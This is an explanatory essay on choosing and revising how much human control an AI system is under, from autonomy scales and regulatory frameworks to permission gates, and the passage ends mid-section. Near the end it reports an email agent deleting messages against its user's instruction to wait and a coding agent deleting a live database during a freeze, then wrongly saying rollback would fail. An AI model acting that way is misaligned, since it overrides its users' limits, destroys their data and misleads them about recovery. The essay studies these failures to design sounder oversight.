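# Choosing and revising the degree of human control over an AI system

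## Control modes and the stages of an AI system's life

A control mode determines who initiates, approves, supervises and can stop an AI system's actions. Any organisation that builds or uses an AI system chooses a mode for each thing the system can do, sometimes without realising it. It can later change the mode, giving the system more freedom after a good record or restoring human oversight after poor performance. Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles took up the problem of choosing and revising control modes in the 1970s, before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

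A retailer uses a customer-service agent, built on a large language model, that reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. In the most cautious set-up, the agent recommends what to do, and an employee opens the payment system and sends the money. In the second, the agent prepares the payment but waits for an employee to approve it. In the third, the agent pays immediately while an employee monitors the refunds and can cancel a payment before it settles or stop the agent altogether. In the fourth, the agent pays without live monitoring, and someone audits one refund in fifty on Friday.

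The model can be identical in all four cases. The retailer has only changed the permissions, the screens and the staff rota.

When an employee pays or approves a refund, a human is in the loop, meaning that an action takes effect only after a person performs or approves it. When an employee has a cancel button, a human is on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the Friday audit, the human is out of the loop. The system acts within preset limits (such as a $50 cap and one refund per customer per month), nobody can intervene in time, and people review the results later. These terms are also used in the debate over autonomous weapons, where they depend on whether a person must start the weapon's action, may abort it, or has no part in it.

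The employee can stop a wrong refund only by catching it "in time". Suppose the agent issues 600 refunds an hour and the bank holds each payment for ten minutes, so about a hundred refunds are pending at any moment. An employee who needs thirty seconds to check each one can check 120 an hour, a fifth of the total. For the other four-fifths, the human is out of the loop, whatever their job title. The job is also hard to do well when refunds are few. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating posts like this, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

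A person who must approve an AI system's decisions may still have little control over them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, use "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard: people must understand how the system reaches its decisions, have a working way to intervene, and remain answerable for the outcome. They admit that the concept has no agreed definition, but it is still a fair test for the refund desk. An employee there who sees only a customer's name and a green button counts as being in the loop but has very little control.

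### Ten levels and four functions

The loop terms are coarse, and aviation has a slightly finer classification. *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Definition of Automation*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, sets out five modes. In the first, there is no automation. In the second, the system suggests actions; in the third, it acts once the person agrees; and in the fourth, the person can only veto its actions. In the fifth, full automation, the person does nothing. The first three refund set-ups match the three middle modes almost exactly. The Friday audit doesn't fit any of the five, because a person is involved but too late to stop the payment.

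The best-known scale of control has ten levels. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their manipulator arms and sensors, and treated the operator's control as varying with the degree of automation. Today the scale usually appears in the form given in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Below is a paraphrase of that version, with the refund agent as an example.

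| Level | What the computer does | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An employee handles the complaint alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Lists refund, replacement, store credit, refusal |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers refund or replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends a $40 refund |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays after ten minutes unless someone cancels |
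| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and posts every refund to a feed |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Pays and keeps a log that staff can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects the case for reporting | Pays and flags refunds that it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Pays and reports nothing |

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. At level 7, the employee is on the loop only if they can still reverse the payment or halt the agent after reading the feed. From level 8 upward, the human is normally out of the loop. The levels are unevenly spaced, and what distinguishes them changes after level 6. Up to that point, they differ in who has the authority to act. From level 7, the computer has all the authority, and the levels differ only in what the person is told.

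The bigger weakness is that one number has to describe a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues instead rated four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

The cautious retailer's system is highly automated at some stages but leaves the last one to a person. The agent fetches the order, the photograph of the kettle, the courier's record and the customer's earlier claims without anyone asking, so acquisition is close to fully automatic. Analysis is nearly as automatic, because the agent works out by itself how likely the claim is to be genuine. Deciding is at level 4, because the agent recommends one outcome, and acting is at level 1, because an employee sends the money by hand.

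A second retailer might do the reverse. Its employees read the complaint, find the order and decide, and then software sends the money, writes the apology and updates the stock count. Both companies can say that a human is in the loop, but they are exposed to different mistakes. If the first retailer's agent leaves an earlier refund out of its summary, the employee will probably refund the customer again, unaware that anything is missing. The second retailer's employee would have seen the earlier refund, but may not notice that the software sent $400 instead of $40.

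There is experimental support for treating the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study that divided a dynamic control task between a person and a computer in various ways. The study tested an idea popular at the time, that intermediate levels of automation keep operators involved and so prevent the poor performance of people who are out of the loop. The effects on operators depended on which function the computer took over. A laboratory control task is quite different from a refund desk, so the result does not show how much human control each function should have there.

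### Five roles for the user

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a method for sorting an organisation's AI agents by risk, traces a line from Sheridan and Verplank's scale through the four-function model to a newer scheme for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the source of that scheme, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role.

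A single example illustrates the levels, and only the agent's autonomy changes from one level to the next. The agent runs on a model that can operate a computer through its screen. It can browse, run code and write documents on an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it, while the agent proposes search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two split the tasks, but the user can take over any of the agent's work at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent or request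 changes, but can no longer take over the work or edit the text directly.

At level 4, the agent contacts the user, called the approver, only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone: a missing password, a dead end, or a consequential action that needs approval. The agent still displays its plan but doesn't ask for an opinion on it. It picks a format for the report and asks the approver only to accept or reject it. The observer, at level 5, can read the activity logs but can influence the agent only through an emergency off-switch that shuts everything down.

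These roles don't quite match the loop terms. An approver is in the loop only for blockers and consequential actions, and everything else goes ahead without sign-off. If the retailer requires approval for refunds above $100, a human is in the loop for a refund on a $300 coffee machine, and on or out of the loop for a refund on the cheaper kettle. The control mode therefore applies to a class of actions rather than to the whole product. Liu and Xu list basic customer support among the low-risk tasks for which an AI system can have full decision-making authority. That seems reasonable for questions about opening hours but less so for payments, though the same agent handles both.

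Liu and colleagues use both vocabularies. One line of their scoring table ranges from a human in the loop for every action, through a human on the loop, to operation without real-time oversight. The assessor separately selects one of the five roles, of which the approver and the consultant are both in the middle band.

"Observer" is also ambiguous. A person with logs and an off-switch is on the loop if the switch can stop harm that is under way, but out of the loop if it comes too late, as when payments have already cleared. "User" is ambiguous too, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. An agent that seeks approval from a second agent therefore sits at level 4 on their scale even with no human in the loop.

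### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system is technically able to do, regardless of what its owner allows. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision that developers make separately from capability. An agent with excellent test scores has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. They add a third quantity, agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. A retailer that worries about refunds can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy by requiring approval for each payment, or reduce its agency by removing the payment tool.

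On this view, a better model is a reason to reconsider whether human approval is needed, but it doesn't settle the question by itself. This matters because people often start to see the approval step as outdated when a better model arrives.

The claim that autonomy can be set separately from capability seems plainly right for lowering autonomy, since anyone can make a capable agent wait for its user. The claim is weaker for raising autonomy. A level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to bring to its user, and Feng and colleagues list doing this reliably among their open questions. Recognising those actions is itself a capability, so an agent that lacks it can't be a safe level 4 agent, even if its design document labels it as one.

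The proposed test also blurs the distinction between how much autonomy developers allow an agent and how capable it is. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the testers add user involvement round by round, starting with simple approvals, until it reaches that rate. But an agent can fall short alone either because its developers told it to wait for approval or because it is bad at the work. The level alone doesn't show which reason applies, though a log of the user's actions may.

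A low level of autonomy does not guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues imagine two agents, one that can earn money entirely by itself and one that needs a single easy approval from its user. A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, though the risks are similar. They also acknowledge that involving the user can make results worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is sensible, and the organisation still has to choose a point below that limit.

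### Who decides, and when

The provider and the deployer share the choice of how much control humans have over the system. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it. In the example, a software company provides the refund agent and the retailer deploys it. One company can be both. The table gives a working division of the decisions between them across the system's life, though contracts and laws can change it.

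| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which control modes the product supports: an approval screen, a payment hold, a stop button | The provider |
| Validation | Whether the agent and the people around it catch wrong refunds in the intended mode | The provider for the product, the deployer for its own staff and refund policy |
| Release | Which mode applies to each class of refund on the first day | The deployer, within what the provider supports |
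| Use | Whether the record justifies more autonomy (promotion) or less (demotion) | The deployer, with the provider's warnings from other customers |
| Modification | Whether the old mode still suits the changed system | Whoever makes the change, and then the deployer |
| Retirement | Who finishes pending refunds and when the agent loses access to payments | The deployer, sometimes because the provider has ended support |

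Decisions made at early stages limit the options at later ones. If the provider never built a payment hold, the retailer cannot put a human on the loop for refunds that clear instantly. It can only require approval for each refund or settle for an audit afterwards.

The degree of human control may need revising even if the designers chose it carefully. *What to Automate* (2013), a human-factors paper, attributes much of automation's disappointing results, including losses of efficiency, performance and safety, to designers who fix its type and level permanently. The paper cites earlier studies for the losses. Its explanation is harder to prove than the losses, but it fits a product like the refund agent, whose model, tools and customers all change within months.

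Feng and colleagues build this into a proposal for "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though renewal might be quick for a minor update. They give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, a significant change because the agent may need approval in new situations. Liu and colleagues likewise tell organisations to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change.

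The retailer can easily miss changes that someone else makes. If the provider replaces the model overnight, the next day the agent is paying refunds under limits that the retailer chose for the old model. Unless the contract requires the provider to give notice, nobody at the retailer knows to reconsider those limits. Staffing changes are also easy to miss. If the retailer halves its review team, the share of refunds that staff check before payment drops by about half, even though the agent, its tools and its written control mode stay the same.

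## Choosing the first control mode

Before the refund agent starts work, the retailer has no record of how the agent treats real customers, so it has to choose the first control mode based on what it knows about the task. The retailer needs to estimate how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there would be to step in. It also needs to consider whether a reviewer could tell a good decision from a bad one, how many decisions the agent will make, and what rights the affected people have. These factors often favor different modes, and the law may rule out some modes regardless.

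### Severity and probability

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, voluntary guidance issued by Singapore's data-protection regulator in 2020, contains a simple grid for choosing a control mode. An organisation first defines harm for its own case, since a wrong diagnosis at a hospital is very different from a bad recommendation at a clothes shop. It then rates the severity and probability of that harm as high or low, which places the system in one of four boxes, and picks a mode: human in the loop, human out of the loop, or human "over the loop", PDPC's usual term for on the loop.

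PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants software to recommend food to customers without staff involvement. The severity is low because customers still decide what to buy. The probability could be high or low, depending on how good the software is. PDPC puts the human out of the loop in both cases, so low severity alone determines the mode. The grid assigns no mode to the two high-severity boxes, where an organisation needs the most help.

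Companies have had to work that part out for themselves. Suade Labs, whose software compiles regulatory reports for financial institutions, keeps a human in the loop because interpreting the results takes specialist knowledge and a wrong report could be expensive for its clients. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank considered the same grid for its anti-money-laundering model and put its staff over the loop. A mistake in either system could leave a financial institution in breach of its duties, yet the two companies chose different modes. The grid gives people a shared way to discuss the choice but doesn't determine which mode they should use.

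Severity also depends on what counts as one harm. A wrong refund on a kettle costs $40, which is low severity for any retailer. But one model handles every claim, so if customers discover wording that always gets them paid, the agent can repeat the mistake 600 times an hour and lose $24,000. The retailer should therefore rate the severity of the total harm the agent could do before someone notices. That could be a week's refunds if the audit happens on Fridays.

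### Reversibility, time and checking

PDPC mentions reversibility only in a footnote, but another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes it one of the main risk factors in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can rebook it, but an agent that sends an email to an outsider can't take it back. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because of what it sets off, such as a contract or a sale. A refund falls in between, because the retailer can ask for the money back, but chasing $40 will often cost more than writing it off.

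Recoverability should be only one factor in how much autonomy companies give their AI agents. Someone has to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may shop elsewhere. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had crossed the boundaries of security tests, The Business Times' opinion piece *Agentic AI needs an undo button* gave recoverability too much weight by arguing that it should determine how much autonomy agents get.

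Lack of time can rule out a control mode. PDPC considers human approval unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. The possible harm in such cases may be severe enough to call for human approval, even though events move too fast for it. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system shut down safely where human control isn't possible. An organisation can sometimes make time for human control by delaying an action, as the retailer does with its ten-minute hold on payments. The retailer should calculate and test whether ten minutes is enough before releasing the system.

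Approval also does little good if the reviewer can't check what they approve. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on the source of a client's wealth, and according to IMDA, the bank's staff validate them. The agents work from tax submissions, annual reports and property documents, so a reviewer can compare a figure in the memo with the document behind it. Claims at the refund desk are harder to check. A photograph shows that the kettle is cracked, but not whether it cracked in the van or in the customer's kitchen. An employee can check the order and the customer's earlier claims, but has to guess where the kettle cracked, much as the agent did.

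If nobody can check the outputs, the case for approval and the case for autonomy are both weaker. A reviewer will miss many errors, and an unsupervised agent will make the same errors with nobody looking. The organisation may do better to change the task so that a check becomes possible, for instance by having the courier photograph each parcel on delivery.

### Volume and the people affected

The ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a reviewer took ten seconds over each, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers on shift. PDPC reports that Grab put the human out of the loop partly for this reason and partly because a poor allocation usually does little or no harm to life. The second reason is essential because high volume makes approval expensive without making unreviewed decisions safe. A company with 5,000 dangerous decisions a minute would have to make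 fewer of them, or make them less dangerous, before automating them.

The last factor is who is harmed. When the agent pays a false claim, the retailer that chose the mode loses money, but when it refuses an honest claim, the loss falls on a customer who had no part in the choice. The imbalance is much greater when a system screens job applicants or assesses loans. PDPC links this factor to reversibility, since a harm is easier to reverse if the affected person can obtain recourse. A retailer that lets the agent refuse refunds without review should at least give customers an easy way to reach an employee.

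### What Singapore's framework for agents adds

PDPC's grid covers a system that makes one kind of decision. An agent can take many kinds of action, so IMDA's framework breaks the severity and probability ratings into factors. Severity depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether it can change records or only read them. Probability depends on the complexity of the task, exposure to untrusted outside content, and how much of the workflow the agent defines for itself. IMDA first published the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents that an outside party provides or operates, because the organisation may see and control less of what those agents do.

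The risk rating is supposed to help decide how much autonomy to allow the agent, but that autonomy is also one of the inputs to the rating. In practice, an organisation has to propose a mode, rate the risk under that mode, and try a more restrictive one if the rating is too high.

IMDA also suggests human approval checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA lists "making payments" as an example of an irreversible action, so on a strict reading an employee would have to approve every refund. But IMDA also describes a mode in which people approve only payments above a set amount. That mode suits a shop better, provided that it also flags a customer who claims ten small refunds in a week.

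The most detailed example in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT support. Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
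|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, after the employee who raised the ticket confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Correcting a link between two systems, diagnosing a failed connection | The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer signs off before anything runs |
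| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | People only |

The third tier shows that an organisation can decide not to use the agent at all for some tasks. The first tier is more doubtful, because the person who confirms each action is the person who asked for it. Someone who requests access to files they shouldn't see will also confirm the request. Dayos treats every action in this tier as reversible, but while an administrator can withdraw the access later, they can't undo what the employee has read in the meantime. IMDA gives no error rates for any of the tiers, so the case shows how a company can reason about the choice but not how well the result works.

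### The cost of approving every action

Where the stakes are ordinary, an organisation can compare the cost of human approval with the losses it prevents. Suppose that a share p of the agent's actions are harmful errors and that each error costs L. A reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the catch rate, and each review costs r, including the cost of the delay. With no review, the expected cost per action is p × L. With approval of every action, it is r plus the errors that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − d) × L. The second sum is smaller when

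p × d × L > r.

The figures below are illustrative. The refund agent makes an error in 1% of refunds, an error costs $200, and a review costs $0.50.

| Expected cost per refund | No review | Approval, d = 60% | Approval, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Errors that get through | $2.00 | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| Total | $2.00 | $1.30 | $2.10 |

At a catch rate of 60%, review prevents $1.20 of losses per refund and costs $0.50, so it is worth doing. At 20%, it prevents only $0.40, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even at 25%. The decision can therefore depend on the catch rate, which few people would think to ask for and which the retailer has to measure before release.

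The same calculation can set an approval limit. If the loss equals the item's price and the error rate is the same at every price, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors is worth paying for when the item costs more than about $83. The refund on the $300 coffee machine should therefore need an employee's approval, while the agent can handle the $40 kettle alone.

Reviewers also block some correct refunds, a cost the formula omits. If an employee wrongly rejects 2% of correct refunds, and each rejection costs $20 in complaints and lost business, that adds about $0.40 per refund. The net gain at a 60% catch rate then falls from $0.70 to about $0.30.

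Reviewing fewer refunds can be better than reviewing them all. If the retailer can pick out a riskier tenth of refunds, such as those to new accounts, and their error rate is 7%, the rate for the other nine-tenths is about 0.33%. Reviewing a risky refund then prevents $8.40 of losses, but reviewing one of the others prevents only $0.40, which doesn't cover the cost of the review. Requiring approval for only the risky tenth saves an average of $0.79 per refund across all refunds, compared with $0.70 for requiring it for every refund. The saving depends on sorting the refunds correctly, and people who commit fraud will try to get into the unreviewed group.

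Review that saves more than it costs can still be a poor form of control. Suppose the retailer tells its staff to spend only a few seconds on each refund, which cuts the cost of a review to $0.10 and the catch rate to 10%. Each review now prevents $0.20 of losses for $0.10, so by the formula it is still better than no review, even though staff miss nine in ten errors. The formula only compares approval with no review, so it can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

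### Harms that an average hides

The calculation suits refunds because they are numerous, each loss is small, and the retailer bears most of the losses itself. It becomes unreliable when one error could be catastrophic. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a review costing $0.50 would catch 40% of such errors, review prevents an expected loss of $0.40 per action and isn't worth its cost. If the true chance is one in a hundred million, review prevents $4 and is clearly worth it. No organisation can run enough tests to distinguish the two probabilities, so the decision depends on a guess. Averaging across many actions also assumes that the organisation survives its losses, and a large enough loss would end it.

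Scoring systems have the same weakness when they average. Liu and colleagues address it with a "critical dimension" rule. Their method scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3, for irreversible actions, averages 1.17, which would look like low risk. Under the rule, one 3 puts the agent in the top tier.

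This rule puts a great many agents in the top tier. Authority to carry out full transactions scores 3, so a refund agent that issues payments on its own is in that tier even with a $50 cap, alongside agents that could shut down a factory. The rule works well for finding cases where an organisation should not rely on expected cost, but it can't rank them.

The formula also fails to protect rights, even with better estimates. If software wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the employer hires someone else and may lose almost nothing. L is then close to zero, so under the formula review is not worth its cost, however badly the software treats applicants. Adding the applicant's own loss to L helps, but small savings on a thousand applications can still outweigh the wrong done to one person. A right is a claim that a person can make regardless of the total costs and savings. An organisation should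 therefore first decide what it owes each affected person and which harms it must prevent almost regardless of expense, then use the cost comparison only for the remaining choices.

### The legal floor in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. An agent that pays refunds on kettles is unlikely to be classified as high-risk, but the same retailer's software for ranking job applicants would be.

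Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the level of oversight required under paragraph 3 depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Under paragraph 4, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, guard against automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

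A deployer can satisfy Article 14 without having a person approve every action, as long as a human on the loop can actually understand and stop the system. Keeping the human out of the loop is much harder to reconcile with paragraph 4, because it means nobody can intervene in time. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Under paragraph 5, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in areas such as law enforcement and border control where this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

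These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

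Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal usually has such effects, but a refused refund on a small purchase probably doesn't. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

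Article 22 therefore allows some important decisions to be made with no human involved, as long as the affected person can have a human intervene afterwards. Employers and lenders can't avoid the article by having an employee who sees only a customer's name click "approve", because European data-protection authorities don't accept a token gesture as human involvement. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

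### Standards still in draft

Article 14 leaves a provider to work out which oversight measures are enough, and a European standard is meant to help. According to the European Commission, a product that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a short abstract from an EU-funded standards project, describes the standard as being for all sectors and mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

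The contents page that DIN has published lists a part on risk management, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, selecting and documenting measures, and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings don't show which category a given risk requires or what a provider must do under each. None of the three mentions approval before an action takes effect, although the draft may cover it elsewhere.

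ISO/IEC 42105, an international document, will offer guidance on the same subject. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the British entry, is labelled "published", but this refers to the draft for comment of 24 November 2025. Neither catalogue entry shows a final edition, so organisations should treat ISO/IEC 42105 as unpublished until one appears.

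### Permission below capability at ExxonMobil

While the standards remain in draft, large companies are writing their own procedures. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe one from ExxonMobil, where they all work. It gives each system a capability level, from C1 to C5, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, which sets how much autonomy the company permits.

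| Level | What the company permits | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carries out one bounded task when a person calls it | Looks up an order on request |
| A2 | Recommends; people carry out every action | Recommends a $40 refund |
| A3 | Carries out a workflow under supervision | Pays after approval, or while an employee can reverse the payment |
| A4 | Pursues a goal within fixed limits; nobody supervises the steps | Pays anything under $50 |
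| A5 | Makes and carries out decisions under a policy that people have authorised | Runs the whole refund desk |

Assessors begin with capability, which sets the highest level the company may consider. For example, a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, taking into account potential impact, reversibility, accountability and any safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the application before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to operate between A1 and A3.

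One of their two examples is an assistant for engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. The assistant searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates the size of equipment a well needs. It can reason, plan and use tools to complete the tasks engineers give it, so the assessors rated it C3, which would allow A3. ExxonMobil nevertheless deployed it at A2, where it gives advice and people take every consequential decision and action.

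The company had three main reasons for its choice. Nobody can verify the assistant's outputs against an independent source of truth. Physical actions are largely irreversible, since a wrong choice of equipment size can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. And interpreting the reports correctly often takes engineering judgement and knowledge that nobody has written down. Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch.

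The first reason is hard to reconcile with that argument. If nobody can verify the outputs independently, it isn't clear how a reviewer will catch the flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues rely on the engineers' expertise, which is plausible for an experienced engineer who knows the well but less so for a new one with dozens of reports to review. They acknowledge that advice can indirectly make human decisions worse. A2 keeps the assistant away from the equipment, which is a good reason to choose it even if the engineers miss a fair number of its mistakes.

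The second example shows how much checking matters. An agent system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data has a higher capability rating, C4, and operates at A3. People can compare its results with the true data, its chains of reasoning are short, and its repairs are reversible. ExxonMobil did not allow A4 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data. Reversing the job might not undo that damage, so a supervisor approves consequential repairs.

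The A-levels don't fully determine the control mode. A3 covers both actions that need approval and actions that people can reverse afterwards, so a system at A3 may have a human in the loop or on the loop, and someone still has to specify which. Judging acceptable risk also depends on ExxonMobil's internal questionnaires, and Zheng and colleagues advise other organisations to use their own. They report no error rates or incidents for either system, but they do document their reasons, so a later reviewer can check whether each one still holds.

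ExxonMobil built the oilfield assistant with that later review in mind. As automatic checks improve for particular small, reversible tasks, the company can move those tasks to A3 and leave the rest at A2. Zheng and colleagues say this doesn't require reassessing the assistant's capability, which is reasonable as long as nobody has replaced the underlying model.

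## Designing a system whose control mode can be changed

Suppose the retailer decides that an employee must approve every refund above $100. It could write this rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it, or it could set up the payment system to reject any refund above $100 that lacks an employee's approval. The two designs usually give the same result, but if the agent ignores or loses the instruction, only the second still blocks unapproved refunds above $100.

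### Two agents with too much access

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that handles email and calendars. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but on the main one it began deleting emails. Ahmed (2026) recounted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

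According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during "context compaction". A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, as Yue's large inbox did, the software replaces older text with a shorter version. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database reports only that it attempted to delete emails.

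Yue meant to be in the loop, but from the start the agent could delete emails without her approval. The system lacked an approval gate outside the model, such as a mail connection that deletes only the messages the user has ticked. With such a gate, losing the instruction would at worst have led to a bad list of suggestions. Yue also had no way to stop the agent from her phone that didn't depend on it obeying a message.

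A coding agent made by the software platform Replit did more serious damage in July 2025, while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback wouldn't work, but it did, and he got the data back.

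The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why it ran the command. The system's design explains the failure better. SaaStr had assumed that the test and live versions of its app used different databases, but they shared one, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The system needed separate databases, with the agent denied permission to write to the live one.

Replit has since restricted its agent's access to the live database. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify that database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app and approves them, and the publishing screen flags any that could remove data. A user who approves changes without reading them can still lose data, but the agent can't delete live data on its own. Replit also released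 a read-only planning mode, which the software vendor Tessl describes as a place to discuss a project without changing its code. SaaStr doubted that such a mode would be a true freeze, since it restricts the agent only while the user stays in it.

### How a rule becomes part of the system

In a sturdier design, the refund agent has no direct access to the retailer's payment account. To refund a $300 coffee machine, it sends a request with the order, the customer and the amount to a separate program. That program looks up the class of action in a table of rules, then carries out the request, holds it, passes it to an employee or refuses it. The retailer's table might look like this.

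| Class of action | Rule | Control mode |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Allow | Out of the loop |
| Refund $100 or less | Hold for ten minutes, then pay, up to $30,000 an hour in total | On the loop, for the refunds that staff have time to check |
| Refund more than $100 | Wait for an employee's approval | In the loop |
| Refuse a refund | Draft the message for an employee to send | In the loop |
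| Change a customer's bank details | Refuse | Closed to the agent |

The hourly limit works even when nobody is watching. An alert, such as one sent when a customer makes a third claim in a week, is useful only if an employee is free to respond, so it can't replace the limit. The log should record each request, the rule that applied, the version of the table and the name of any approver. Without the version, nobody can later tell which mode was in force when a bad refund went out. The stop control should cancel the agent's access to the payment program, because that works whatever the agent does next.

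This design also makes the mode easy to change. If the retailer raises the approval limit from $100 to $150, refunds between those amounts move from in the loop to on the loop, and every other row stays the same. If the change goes badly, the retailer can restore the old limit in a minute, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

### Four ways to intervene

The AI Act's four interventions (disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system in a safe state) each need different engineering.

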